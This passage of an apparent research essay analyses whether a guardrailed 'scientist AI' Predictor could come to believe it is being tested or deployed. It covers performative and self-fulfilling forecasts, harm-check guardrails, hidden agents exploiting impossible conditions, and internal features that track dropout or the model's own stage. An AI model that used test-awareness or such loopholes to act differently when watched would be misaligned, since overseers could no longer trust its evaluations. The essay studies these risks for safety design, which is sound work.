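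The description "the answer given at noon" also refers to one occasion, whereas the variable Q̃(*r*|*c*) refers to the answer to a certain question and includes no time. The full symbol is Q̃ₙ, where *n* is the number of records in the dataset, but Bengio and colleagues drop the subscript once they have fixed the dataset. Two systems trained on the same records would share the name, even if they ran in different buildings and one was still in testing.

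Q̃ is therefore a name, much like "John Perry" in the supermarket story. A network could learn a great deal about Q̃ without representing Q̃'s answers as its own.

### The Predictor, its released answers and the guardrail

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the trained Predictor, Q, from the released answers, Q̃, and from the guardrailed policy, γ_Q, the rule for releasing answers that their safety theorem covers. So it's also not quite accurate to call Q̃ the network's own answers.

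LawZero illustrates the difference with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q gives the statement a probability of 55%. Before releasing this number, the scaffold obtains the probability that releasing it would cause harm, 30% in the example, and the probability of the same harm if the system released nothing. Under the rule γ_Q, the system withholds the number if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Suppose the second probability were 1%. Releasing the number would then raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 30:70, about 42-fold, and the system would presumably return its symbol for "no prediction" instead.

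In this case Q's estimate is 0.55, while Q̃ is "no prediction". A different release rule could change Q̃ without changing Q. If someone asked a scientist AI what "I" referred to, there would be at least two reasonable candidates, the network and the whole system that contains it. The language has special variables for what the system releases but none for the network, which people can refer to only by description.

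### Does removing "I" remove self-location?

Bengio and colleagues introduced contextualization to separate what is true from what people say, and to stop the network from imitating human writers. They don't argue that a network trained without indexical sentences would have no self-locating beliefs. The assessment that follows is an analysis of their definitions.

The format rules out two direct routes to a self-locating belief. The network never has to continue "I am a language model" as the speaker. And since no valid question means "this network is being tested now", training can't directly reward the network for assigning that claim a high or low probability. The posterior that the network is supposed to approximate has no probability for that claim either. The network could still form a self-locating belief as a by-product of learning something else.

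The format keeps the information in first-person text. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could still recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good Predictor by asking for the probability that a document's continuation begins with a particular word. The network could thus predict what a chatbot in testing would write after "I am", but the prediction would be about that chatbot.

Dates and descriptions can give the network more information about its own case. Suppose a user asks "Are you being tested?" on 1 March 2027. The scaffold has to turn this into a valid question, perhaps "Is someone testing version 3 of LawZero's Predictor on 1 March 2027?" Because the scaffold would already have replaced "you" and added the date, the network could answer from general knowledge, like the journalist who had read the developers' plans. To go further, it would have to represent the version in the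 question as itself. Perry's amnesiac in the library could not take that step from his books alone.

Earlier questions may also provide clues. The scaffold can include them in the context when it asks about harm. Thousands of customers' questions about invoices and medicines probably look quite different from a developer's test set, so the earlier questions could reveal whether the system is being tested or used by customers, even if none of them states this.

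Conversion errors are harder to assess. If a converter stored "I am being tested" as a factual observation, the network would receive it as true, with no source to show who "I" was. One such mistake would probably have little effect. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety depends on them.

The error would be more serious if the language models that do the labelling regularly left phrases such as "this system" or "the current model" in the hypotheses. The Predictor would then see many statements about an unnamed system at an unstated time, and could come to treat them as statements about one particular thing. It is unclear whether it would take that thing to be itself. When asked which part of the programme might prove difficult, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out a related problem, that the meaning of an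 unobserved hypothesis might drift during training.

The inference also assumes that a network can believe only what its language can express. Cappelen and Dever's robot moves its own arms because of its wiring, without any sentence about which object it is, and a network might also keep track of its situation without words. Bengio and colleagues concede that a Predictor's internal workings could contain beliefs that the language can't express. Some evidence about the stage might not come through the text, such as the blanked-out activity that language models detected in the experiments listed on LawZero's *Research* page.

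All of this assumes a Predictor trained from scratch on converted text, as the 2026 paper requires. But LawZero's first guardrail is supposed to start from an existing language model, and Bengio said in the interview that the mathematical guarantees would then no longer hold. Further training on converted text might teach such a model to keep claims and facts apart, but it might not erase what the model had already learned from unconverted first-person sentences.

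## Can a system forecast the effects of its own answers without identifying them as its own?

Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. If a trusted system announced that a bank was likely to fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In the 2026 design, the network does not have to recognize the announcement as its own to allow for this effect, because ordinary code outside the network handles that.

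Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that performative predictions can also cause their own failure. For example, a forecast of crime in one district may bring in enough police to prevent it.

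Developers often deal with such effects by retraining. They release a model, collect data on what happens next, fit a new model to those data and repeat. If this process settles, the final model is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that result from the final model's release. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of continual learning methods reaches this kind of stability. But a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible error. A review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

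Retraining does not require a model to represent its own influence, which reaches it only through the data. But retraining requires repeated trials, and some events, such as the failure of a particular bank, happen only once. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead estimates the effects of an answer before anyone releases it.

### Setting an answer and observing one

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Researchers write this as "do", so do(Q̃(y|x) = 0.9) means that someone sets the released answer to 0.9.

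Setting a value supports different conclusions from observing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of banks have hidden losses. Inspectors who have seen the books announce a high risk for 90% of these banks and for 10% of the sound ones. Anyone who hears a high-risk announcement about a bank should raise its probability of hidden losses from 0.2 to about 0.69, by the same calculation as in the wet lawn example. Now suppose the scaffold is trying out "high risk" as an answer it might release. This gives no new information about the books, so the probability of hidden losses should stay at 0.2. The probability that depositors will withdraw their money tomorrow should still rise, because they would read the answer.

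More generally, the requirement is that adding do(Q̃(y|x) = q) to a question may change the Predictor's estimates of the future but must not change its estimates of the past. The past here means the dataset and anything that could have caused it.

To teach the Predictor the difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on statements that use the do notation. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a released prediction has an effect and adding the results to the dataset. The approach also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that governed some past event. The Predictor could therefore learn how depositors respond to a forecast from how they responded to other forecasters, such as newspapers and central banks.

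The scaffold then looks for a number that remains the Predictor's estimate after allowing for the effect of releasing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y|x) = q))

Because q appears on both sides, the equation may have one solution, several or none. Bengio and colleagues stress that the posterior is not circular in this way. For each q, the question on the right has a single correct answer, and the problem arises only in choosing q.

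### Three bank runs

Suppose the system publishes a probability q of a bank run, and let f(q) be the true probability of a run after publication. For simplicity, assume that the Predictor estimates f(q) exactly.

**A gradual response.** Each increase in the published figure frightens a few more depositors, and the true probability after publishing q is f(q) = 0.1 + 0.6q. The consistent forecast satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.6q, which gives q = 0.25. Publishing 0.1 would make the true probability 0.16, publishing 0.16 would make it 0.196, and further corrections would approach 0.25. The scaffold can release 0.25 if the guardrail allows it.

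Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain why this case is easy. A consistent forecast always exists if f has no jumps, and there is only one if a change in the published figure moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. Here that fraction is 0.6.

They also show that rewarding a forecaster for accuracy need not produce the consistent forecast. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. At this bank, the expected penalty for a forecast q is 0.1 + 0.4q − 0.2q². This is 0.1875 for the consistent forecast of 0.25, but only 0.1 for a forecast of 0, even though the true probability would then be 10%. The forecast of 0 has a lower penalty because it calms depositors, which makes the outcome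 easier to predict. The 2026 design avoids this incentive because its training never scores the Predictor on what happens after a release.

If depositors panic only when the published figure reaches 0.5, then f(q) is 0.1 for any q below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are consistent, and either would be accurate if the system published it. The system therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although the choice may determine whether the bank survives.

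Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that a powerful predictor can control people by choosing among predictions that would each come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the scaffold, rather than the network, to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they permit is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If a bank run counts as harm, the scaffold releases the forecast of 0.1. The guardrail gives some further protection. If the probability of a run would be 0.1 with no forecast, publishing 0.9 would multiply the odds of a run by 81.

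There can be many more than two consistent forecasts. In one example from the 2026 paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move becomes the true probability.

If the central bank instead promises to cover all deposits as soon as the published figure reaches 0.5, the two values are swapped, so f(q) is 0.9 for any q below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is consistent, because a forecast below 0.5 makes a run likely and a forecast of 0.5 or more makes one unlikely. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem, in which someone tries to map the route of an unfinished road while the builders read each map and build the road to contradict it.

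Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then release the number that comes closest to satisfying the equation. Here that number is 0.5, but publishing it would make the true probability 0.1. A forecast of 0.49 would be almost as close to the true probability it produces, which is 0.9. The scaffold can also withhold its answer, but this is not always safer. If silence also led to a 90% chance of a run, publishing 0.5 would probably save the bank, even though the forecast would be badly wrong. The guardrail would allow this answer, since it blocks only answers that increase the predicted risk.

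### The code that releases the answer

In all three examples, the Predictor answers a question about a named forecast. It is like an economist whom a newspaper editor hires to fill in a table. For each probability of a bank run that a certain newspaper might print, the economist estimates how likely a run would be if that forecast appeared. The economist has to know how many people read the newspaper and how much they trust it, but not that this newspaper is the client. The editor finds a row in which the forecast equals the economist's estimate and sends that number to the printer. Only the editor needs to know that the forecast in the table is the one about to appear in print.

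The scaffold does the editor's job. It tries different values of q, compares each with the Predictor's reply and writes the chosen value to the output. Its programmers set it up so that the variable Q̃(y|x) describes that output. The network can do its part with a third-person model of Q̃.

It would even be a mistake for the network to treat the number it is computing as the released answer mentioned in its query. During the check, the network estimates how probable y is, given x and do(Q̃(y|x) = q). The released answer is the answer to the shorter query, which asks how probable y is given x alone. The scaffold only uses the network's output during the check to compare it with q.

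The plain question, without any "do", is a harder test. If an answer will affect the outcome and has not yet been fixed, a good estimate has to average over the answers the system might release. Bengio and colleagues assume in their example of the moving number that all released answers are equally probable in advance. Under the same assumption, the plain estimate for the bank with the gradual response would be about 0.4, and publishing 0.4 would make the true probability 0.34. The paper defines q, the number the scaffold starts from, in two different ways. It is an approximate solution to the consistency equation in the description of the harm check, but the plain estimate in the release rule. The examples suggest that the consistent forecast is the better choice.

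An accurate description of LawZero's system could give the network the same information about the answer to be released as a self-locating belief that the answer was its own. If the network had learned that the scaffold releases consistent forecasts, it could work out that the answer would be 0.25 without representing the system as the one it belongs to.

The combination of network and scaffold does not seem to locate itself, although it treats one variable in its world model as the one its output sets, which is why it publishes 0.25 rather than 0.1. In a person, the belief "this forecast is mine" might play that role, but the system seems closer to Cappelen and Dever's robot, which needs only its wiring to move its own arms. The code connects an output to a name but carries no information about the network's size, maker or stage. If developers ran the same code in a test and sent the answers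 to a log file, the Predictor would still estimate how depositors would react, and nothing in the code would show that nobody was reading them.

The link could also be wrong without either part of the system representing the mistake. If a programmer accidentally sent the answer about one bank to the page for another, the published forecast would be wrong even though the Predictor's estimates might all be correct. But engineers can look for this kind of error in the code, which would be much harder if the link were encoded in the network's weights.

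### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

A model runs into trouble when it doesn't distinguish what it has produced from what it has observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box, so in these records an opened box always contains the prize.

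The model then has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is, and picks one at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's choices in its data, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked. It would have done the same for the other box had it picked that one. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. They fix it by treating the model's choice as an intervention, so that the choice does not count as evidence about where the prize already was.

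They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model chose the best machine 60% of the time. The researchers ran the model three times treating its earlier choices as evidence and three times treating them as interventions, for 20 rounds each. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a worse one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. Six runs are only an illustration, but they fit the expectation that a model tends to repeat its own choices when it mistakes them for an expert's.

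A language model's choices are the tokens it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps claiming cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. They attribute the error to the model treating its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu. To prevent this, the model has to process the user's tokens differently from its own. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the same token as two entirely different symbols, depending on who wrote it. Two possible tokens at each of three positions then give 64 possible histories instead of eight, and training has to cover both versions of each token because either party might write any part of a conversation.

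So the remedy requires someone to mark which tokens are the model's own. The software that runs the model can supply the mark, because it already records who wrote what. The network has to learn to draw different conclusions from marked tokens, but it need not represent the mark as meaning "mine", even though the marking looks like a basic form of self-recognition. Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to a brain mechanism that sends the sensory system a copy of each command to the muscles. According to one hypothesis, this is why people can't tickle themselves. The mechanism plausibly works without any belief about who is doing the tickling.

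The reason for the mark isn't specific to the self, either. A choice of box is evidence about the prize only if it depends on information that the model lacks. The expert's choice did, but the model's own choice did not, and neither would a stranger's choice made by tossing a coin.

Bengio and colleagues allow the training data for a later Predictor to include records of an earlier one's released answers and their effects. If the earlier Predictor learned from a subset of the same data, treating its forecast that a bank would fail as independent evidence would count that data twice. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own published text would similarly confirm its delusions. Contextualization could help, because each record names its source. Given a label such as "version 2 of LawZero's Predictor" and information about what version 2 learned from, version 3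 should be able to discount the forecast without regarding version 2 as an earlier self.

### Agents inside the world they model

Treating an answer as an intervention means pretending that it comes from outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, so he can think about the whole game without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and may meet copies of herself. Any real AI system is in Emmy's position, but most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

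Emmy has difficulty predicting what would happen if she did something she knows she won't do. Ordinary conditional probability can't help, because she would have to divide zero by zero. The scaffold would face the same problem if it asked the Predictor for the probability of a bank run given that the system publishes 0.9, when the Predictor was certain that the system would publish 0.25. The "do" notation avoids this by setting the answer directly, regardless of how the system could have arrived at it.

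Demski and Garrabrant accept that such problems look easy from outside, where someone has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. They think most of the difficulty lies in making that division. In the 2026 design, the designers make it in advance by naming the variable through which the system affects the world and writing the code that sets it, so the Predictor never has to find the boundary.

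Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their theoretical agents have goals, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole universe, including the agent. If the agent gives the true universe some probability from the start, its predictions converge on the truth about both its surroundings and itself.

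Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of one AI must each decide whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent that regards its choice as an intervention will defect. An agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice, so it cooperates. The two copies do tend to choose alike, so this reasoning isn't the delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. In the example of the boxes, by contrast, the model's choice had no connection with the prize.

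Copies could matter for a scientist AI too. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts from the same system, and the probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.3q₁ + 0.3q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two figures. If both papers send the system exactly the same question, they share one Q̃ variable. Setting it changes both figures, so the consistent forecast is again 0.25.

If each paper adds some background of its own, there are two questions and two variables. In the harm check, Bengio and colleagues' intervention changes one answer and leaves the rule for all the others unchanged. Suppose the scaffold does the same when it looks for a consistent forecast, and the Predictor forecasts that the other paper will print 0.5. The scaffold then solves q₁ = 0.25 + 0.3q₁ and gets about 0.36. The same reasoning gives 0.36 for the other paper, but the true probability is about 0.31. An agent of the kind Meulemans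 and colleagues describe could avoid the error by treating its own figure as evidence of what the other paper would print. The Predictor could also avoid it with a better third-person forecast. If it correctly forecast that the other paper would print 0.25, the scaffold would also get 0.25. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work the question of how several Predictors would affect one another.

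### Forecasting a world without the system

Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the system make its predictions about an imagined world, as a defence against hidden agents. This is also a simpler way to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts. The system would predict as if it did not exist, or as if its output had no effect, perhaps because someone deleted it at once. Since its answer would have no influence in that world, the system would not need to account for that influence or choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

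Even if the system correctly forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, the forecast can be inaccurate about the real world, where people do read it. Suppose the probability of a run at the bank with the gradual response would be 0.1 without a forecast. The system would publish 0.1, and the true probability would become 0.16. The error is much larger at the bank that the central bank is ready to rescue. If the probability of a run there were 0.9 without a forecast, the system would publish 0.9, the central bank would step in, and the true probability would fall to 0.1.

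For many questions, a system would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring the effects of its own answers. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the weather. A guardrail would also lose little, because it usually estimates the harm an action would do if it went ahead, and its answer mainly affects whether the action goes ahead. The loss would be greatest for forecasts about elections, markets and other matters in which people respond to what they read, and it would grow as more people came to trust the system.

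The imagined world can also conflict with the data. If the dataset contains news reports about LawZero's products, a world in which those products never existed has a probability of zero or close to it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined, so any answer would count as correct, and a hidden agent could exploit this. Supposing that someone will delete the next answer is safer because it contradicts nothing in the dataset. The harm check in the 2026 design uses a similar supposition to compare releasing an answer with releasing none.

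The question has to describe the system in order to exclude it from the imagined world, and a third-person description is again enough. The network could estimate what would happen without "version 3 of LawZero's Predictor" even if it had no belief about which version it was. But the description has to be correct. If LawZero had released version 4 and nobody had updated the question, the imagined world would still contain the system whose influence the developers meant to remove.

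## Would Bayesian updating on human text produce self-locating beliefs?

A system could learn a third-person description of itself partly from its training data, because the choice of records is evidence about the people who collected them. The exact posterior, computed by Bayes' rule without approximation, could probably include a description of the system trained on those records, based on this evidence. But it cannot represent the further claim "and I am that system". The trained network only approximates the posterior, so it might contain something the posterior lacks.

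### Which statements the collectors chose

Suppose a dataset contains ten true records of trials in which patients did better on a new lung drug than on a placebo. Suppose a useful drug would win 90% of such trials and a useless one 50%. If someone picked the ten trials at random, ten wins are about 357 times more probable if the drug is useful (0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.5¹⁰). If the manufacturer ran 200 trials and picked ten that the drug won, those wins are almost worthless as evidence, since even a useless drug would have won far more than ten.

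The ten records are true in both cases, so a system that took only their truth into account couldn't distinguish a fair sample from a biased one. To deal with data collection properly, Bengio and colleagues add selection variables to the world model. The value of the selection variable Xᵢ is the statement that the collectors chose as record number *i*. For a dataset of *n* records, x₁ to xₙ, the posterior is:

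Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior. Contextualization should let only true statements into the dataset, so the truth of each record follows from its selection.

The selections can also show when and why someone collected the data. Suppose the records are in random order, and none of the first hundred describes anything later than March 2027. If the collectors had continued until December, and 10% of their records came from after March, the probability of finding none of those later records in the first hundred would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The posterior would therefore strongly favour a collection that ended in March.

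The dataset's format is evidence of its purpose, because few people have any reason to convert millions of documents into statements about who said what. Fewer still would add toy examples in which releasing a prediction changes the outcome, as Bengio and colleagues suggest doing for the Predictor. The dataset's size is weaker evidence. The definition contains an endless series of selection variables and the dataset fixes only the first *n*, so the posterior is conditioned on someone having collected at least *n* records, but not on their having stopped there.

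How far these inferences go depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues treat the selection variables as exogenous, which means that no equation in a causal model explains why the collectors chose a statement. The prior could still connect these choices with facts about the collectors, but they say only that it should be broad and neutral, for example by favouring short causal models. Under a prior in which every collector chooses in the same way, information about the system's own collectors could come only from what the records report, such as news about LawZero.

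### From the dataset to the system trained on it

If the prior does make the connection, the March cut-off, the unusual format and news reports could together give a high posterior probability to the statement "LawZero completed a dataset in March 2027 and will train version 3 of its Predictor on it". This is a forecast, since training comes after data collection, but a fairly safe one. The posterior could also indicate which subjects version 3 will have little information about and how its developers will probably test it.

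The posterior might even assign a probability near 1 to the statement that a system trained on exactly this dataset exists or soon will. That statement is general, and may be true of only one system. But a valid statement can't contain an indexical, so "this dataset" would have to be replaced, for example with LawZero's own name for the dataset. The posterior would then also need to connect that name with the records it is conditioned on, by assigning high probability to the statement that LawZero's collectors chose X₁, X₂ and so on.

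This inference is the closest the ideal design comes to locating itself, but it locates only the data. The possible worlds in the world model single out one series of records, though no individual or time, and the posterior can be used to infer where in the world that series came from.

A network would need more than the data to identify itself. LawZero might train twenty networks on the same records, starting each from different random weights, then test them all and release one. All twenty would be trained toward the same posterior, so that posterior can't indicate which of the twenty a given network is. The records also stay the same when a network moves from training to testing or deployment, so they can't indicate its current stage.

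The posterior is also a different kind of thing from a network. It is a mathematical function of the prior and the data, and its answer to a question is the same whether LawZero's network, a rival's network or no network calculates it. Because it isn't a particular machine, there is no fact about which machine it is. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being one. It may likewise contain a very detailed model of version 3. A network, by contrast, runs on certain computers at a certain time. Like one of Lewis's gods, it could represent every general fact about itself and still lack the self-locating one.

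### What a detail about the data's origin has to save

Under a prior that favours short theories, adding a detail about the data's origin lowers a theory's initial probability. If the detail takes 40 bits to write down, the theory starts out about a trillion times less probable than the same theory without it.

The detail can make up for this by improving predictions. Suppose it makes each record about 0.07% more probable, which saves 0.001 bits per record. After 40,000 records, it has saved as many bits as it takes to specify, and the two theories are equally probable. After 50,000, the theory with the detail is 1,024 times as probable as its rival. In general, a detail that takes L bits to specify and saves *s* bits per record makes up for its initial improbability after L/*s* records. A detail that saves nothing remains as improbable as it was at the start, however large the dataset.

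Bengio and colleagues use this reasoning for another purpose. They expect that if the Predictor gave a statement a hidden meaning, the extra complexity would count against that meaning unless it explained more of the data.

The table applies the test to several details about the origin of a text dataset.

| Detail | What it would help to predict about the records |
|---|---|
| The collectors stopped in March 2027 | None of them describes a later event |
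| The collectors had licences from certain publishers | The same sources keep appearing |
| A particular language model did the conversion | Certain phrases recur in the converted statements |
| The builders wanted the system to forecast the effects of its answers | Some describe toy cases in which a prediction changed the outcome |
| The finished network will have a certain size | Nothing |
| Developers are now testing the network | Nothing |

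Adding the cut-off date to a theory lengthens it by about 8 bits, enough to pick one month out of twenty years. If the theory without the date gave each record a 10% chance of coming from a later month, adding the date saves about 0.15 bits per record, which makes up for the extra length after only 53 records.

The network's size and training stage don't help explain the records, because the collectors finished before training began. The posterior could still include an estimate of the size based on LawZero's published plans, which an outsider could also make.

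The figure of 40 bits is only rough, because it depends on the choice of programming language. The Solomonoff prior, the standard formal prior of this kind, measures a hypothesis by the length of a computer program, which varies from one language to another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that different choices of language give different predictions, although these converge as data accumulate. If the same detail took 400 bits in another language, it would need 400,000 records instead of 40,000, which is still few compared with the text that developers use to train a language model.

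A more serious difficulty is that a pattern may take fewer bits to state than its explanation. "No record is later than March 2027" predicts the cut-off without mentioning LawZero. To remain probable, the longer explanation has to predict something more, such as toy forecasting cases in the same dataset. But a good theory of the news already includes LawZero, so picking it out of a thousand organisations that might have collected the data adds only about 10 bits.

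The Predictor also benefits less directly from the saving than an ordinary language model would. A language model has to predict the text in its dataset, so any regularity in what the collectors chose can help it reduce its error. The Predictor is scored in training on its estimates of whether statements are true, so knowing who chose the records helps only where it changes one of those estimates, as in the case of the ten drug trials.

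### Locating an observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, set out a formal version of this trade-off for theories of physics. A theory in his sense is a program that generates a whole universe. A second program extracts from that universe what one observer sees, and Hutter calls this step observer localization. Among the pairs of programs that reproduce the observations exactly, he chooses the pair with the shortest total length. For theories that only give probabilities, he minimizes a sum of three terms:

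length of the theory + length of the observer program + |log₂ P(observations)|

The third term is the number of bits needed to record the observations using the theory. A 40-bit detail adds to one of the first two terms and offsets that increase by reducing the third.

Hutter includes the observer because a theory may be useless for prediction even if it contains everything. Suppose we write the counting numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program can produce this string, and every finite string of binary digits appears somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of our universe. But nobody can use the string to predict anything without knowing where that record is, and specifying its position takes about as many digits as writing out the record.

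In the universe that physicists describe, by contrast, specifying an observer's location takes little information. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth from eight planets, and 33 for one person from seven billion. The total, 111 bits, is tiny compared with the amount of information a person observes in a lifetime.

Lewis argued that a map can be accurate without a dot for the reader's position. Hutter argues that such a map may still be useless for predicting what the reader will see. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that self-location is worth adding when the task is to predict one's own observations. Hutter builds this task into his theory by assuming that an observer's whole experience is a single, growing sequence of binary digits. *Law without law* (2017) starts even more directly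 from the observer and applies the same kind of induction to the question "what will I see next?"

The Predictor has to assess whether a statement is true, and it can do this with a model of the world that doesn't mark its own place in it. In the 2026 design, only the selection variables resemble Hutter's sequence of observations. His observer program would therefore correspond to a description of how LawZero's staff chose the records, which need not mention the network.

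Updating could favour an accurate self-description if a system's own behaviour were part of the data, as it is for the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Such a description helps an agent predict its own actions, so the data can start to favour it from the agent's first action. The Predictor's dataset, by contrast, is complete before it gives any answers. A later version might learn from records of an earlier version's answers, but those records would favour an accurate description of the earlier version rather than the later one.

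### What the network might contain besides the posterior

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the network's answers match the posterior on every question in a fixed set. They accept that a real network will never represent a fully consistent probability distribution, and they leave it to future work to measure how far a limited computing budget keeps the network's answers from the posterior. Even a perfect match would constrain only the answers, so two networks could give identical answers and have quite different internal features.

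Some of those features could track the network's own circumstances. Developers sometimes use dropout, which sets random parts of a network's internal activity to zero during training, and turn it off before release. In the earlier wet-lawn example, the best estimate of the probability of rain is 0.69 if the lawn is wet and about 0.03 if it is dry. Suppose one internal signal is 1 when the lawn is wet and 0 when it is dry. If dropout sets this signal to 0 on a wet morning, the network will output about 0.03, as if the lawn were dry. A network that could detect that this had happened would predict better by ignoring the signal and outputting 0.2, the overall frequency of rain.

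Training would reinforce a feature that detects dropout because the feature makes the answers more accurate. Dropout is switched off after release, so the feature would then stay inactive. The feature would therefore carry information about whether the network is in training or has been released, even though the dataset has no record of this and no valid question is about it.

Nobody has shown this in a scientist AI. But *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the LawZero experiments mentioned earlier, in which models detected such interference even though, according to the models' documentation, their developers had not used it in training. The researchers think a simple measuring tool should easily read the signal from a model's internal activity, but they are puzzled by how a model connects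 the signal with the word "dropout".

Until a network made a similar connection, its dropout detector would respond to dropout but would not amount to a belief that the network was in training. Developers could remove this signal by training without dropout, as many developers of recent language models do.

Eliciting latent knowledge, a term from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is the general problem of finding out what a network internally represents. This is difficult because a network's answers may not match its internal representations. The 2026 design reduces this problem by using the same language for observed facts and hidden causes, so developers can ask about a hidden cause directly. The Explainer also has to state the hypotheses behind an answer, and training penalizes an explanation whose probabilities don't support its conclusion.

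Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network could still hold beliefs that the language can't express. They add that a network may have made deductions in its hidden layers that never appear in its answers, and that this would not violate their standard for avoiding overconfidence.

Self-locating belief is particularly hard to test for. With most hidden knowledge, such as whether a drug is toxic, developers can ask a clear question and worry about whether the answer is honest. But the language has no way to ask whether the network treats version 3 as itself, and the network may answer every question the language can express the same way whether it does or not. To find the difference, developers would have to examine the network's internal activity, or change its circumstances while keeping the question the same.

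Bengio and colleagues reply that their safety argument doesn't require a full solution. They argue that a hidden process would be dangerous only if it caused many coordinated errors, and that training penalizes such errors. If they are right, a hidden self-locating belief could do only limited harm, but that is no reason to think the belief would be absent.

### Would training have a reason to build the belief?

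The best argument against expecting a self-locating belief is that it wouldn't improve the answers that training scores. Every question concerns a statement whose truth doesn't depend on who is answering, so the correct probability is the same for every network trained on the data, at every stage of training, and general knowledge is enough to work it out. If training builds only what improves the answers, it should not produce a belief about which network is answering.

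The weak point is the step from the correct answer to the best answer a particular network can give. These differ in the dropout example, where the correct probability of rain stays at 0.69 but the impaired network does better to answer 0.2. They also differ when computing power is limited. The statement "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7" is either provable or refutable, so its ideal probability is 1 or 0, but a network that can't do the calculation should answer about 0.1. To answer this way only when necessary, the network needs some internal measure of what it can and can't work out.

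In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training the Scientist AI to learn how much to trust its own outputs. This is a limited kind of self-knowledge, because a network could judge its own reliability well without representing its name, its maker or whether anyone is testing it.

The best argument that it would is that using itself as a model of similar systems may be efficient for a network. Suppose version 3 has to estimate how version 2 answered a question. It could learn a separate model of version 2, but it might be simpler to work out its own answer and adjust for the differences. Meulemans and colleagues expect their agents to do something similar, and show that a prior favouring simple universes also favours universes that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. If version 3 also had features that tracked its reliability and its stage, it would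 have many of the parts of a self-locating belief. Linking those parts to what it had read about Predictors might take only a small change to its weights.

This argument works only if the link improves some of the answers scored in training. Version 3 can reuse its own calculations to predict version 2 without knowing that it is version 3. The link would have a clearer benefit if a test report stated that version 3 overestimates the toxicity of new drugs. If the scaffold included this report in a question about a drug, a network that recognized itself as version 3 could lower its estimate, while a network with only general knowledge would have no basis for doing so.

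Recognizing itself in the report would be useful to the network, but training may not have taught it to do so. The developers can write the report only after testing version 3, which learns from records they collected earlier. Training would reward the network for recognizing itself if the developers tested version 3 partway through, added the results to its questions and then continued training. Otherwise, training on the records and questions would reward the network for tracking its own reliability, but much less for identifying itself as version 3.

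## How would a model weigh whether it is in training, testing or deployment?

If a network did come to represent itself, and nothing in a question revealed why someone had asked it, what probability should the network give to "this network is being tested"? Philosophers have studied similar problems about people who wake up without knowing which of several duplicates they are, or what day it is. Most of them agree on the answer when the number of possible positions is fixed, but not when it is uncertain.

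### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

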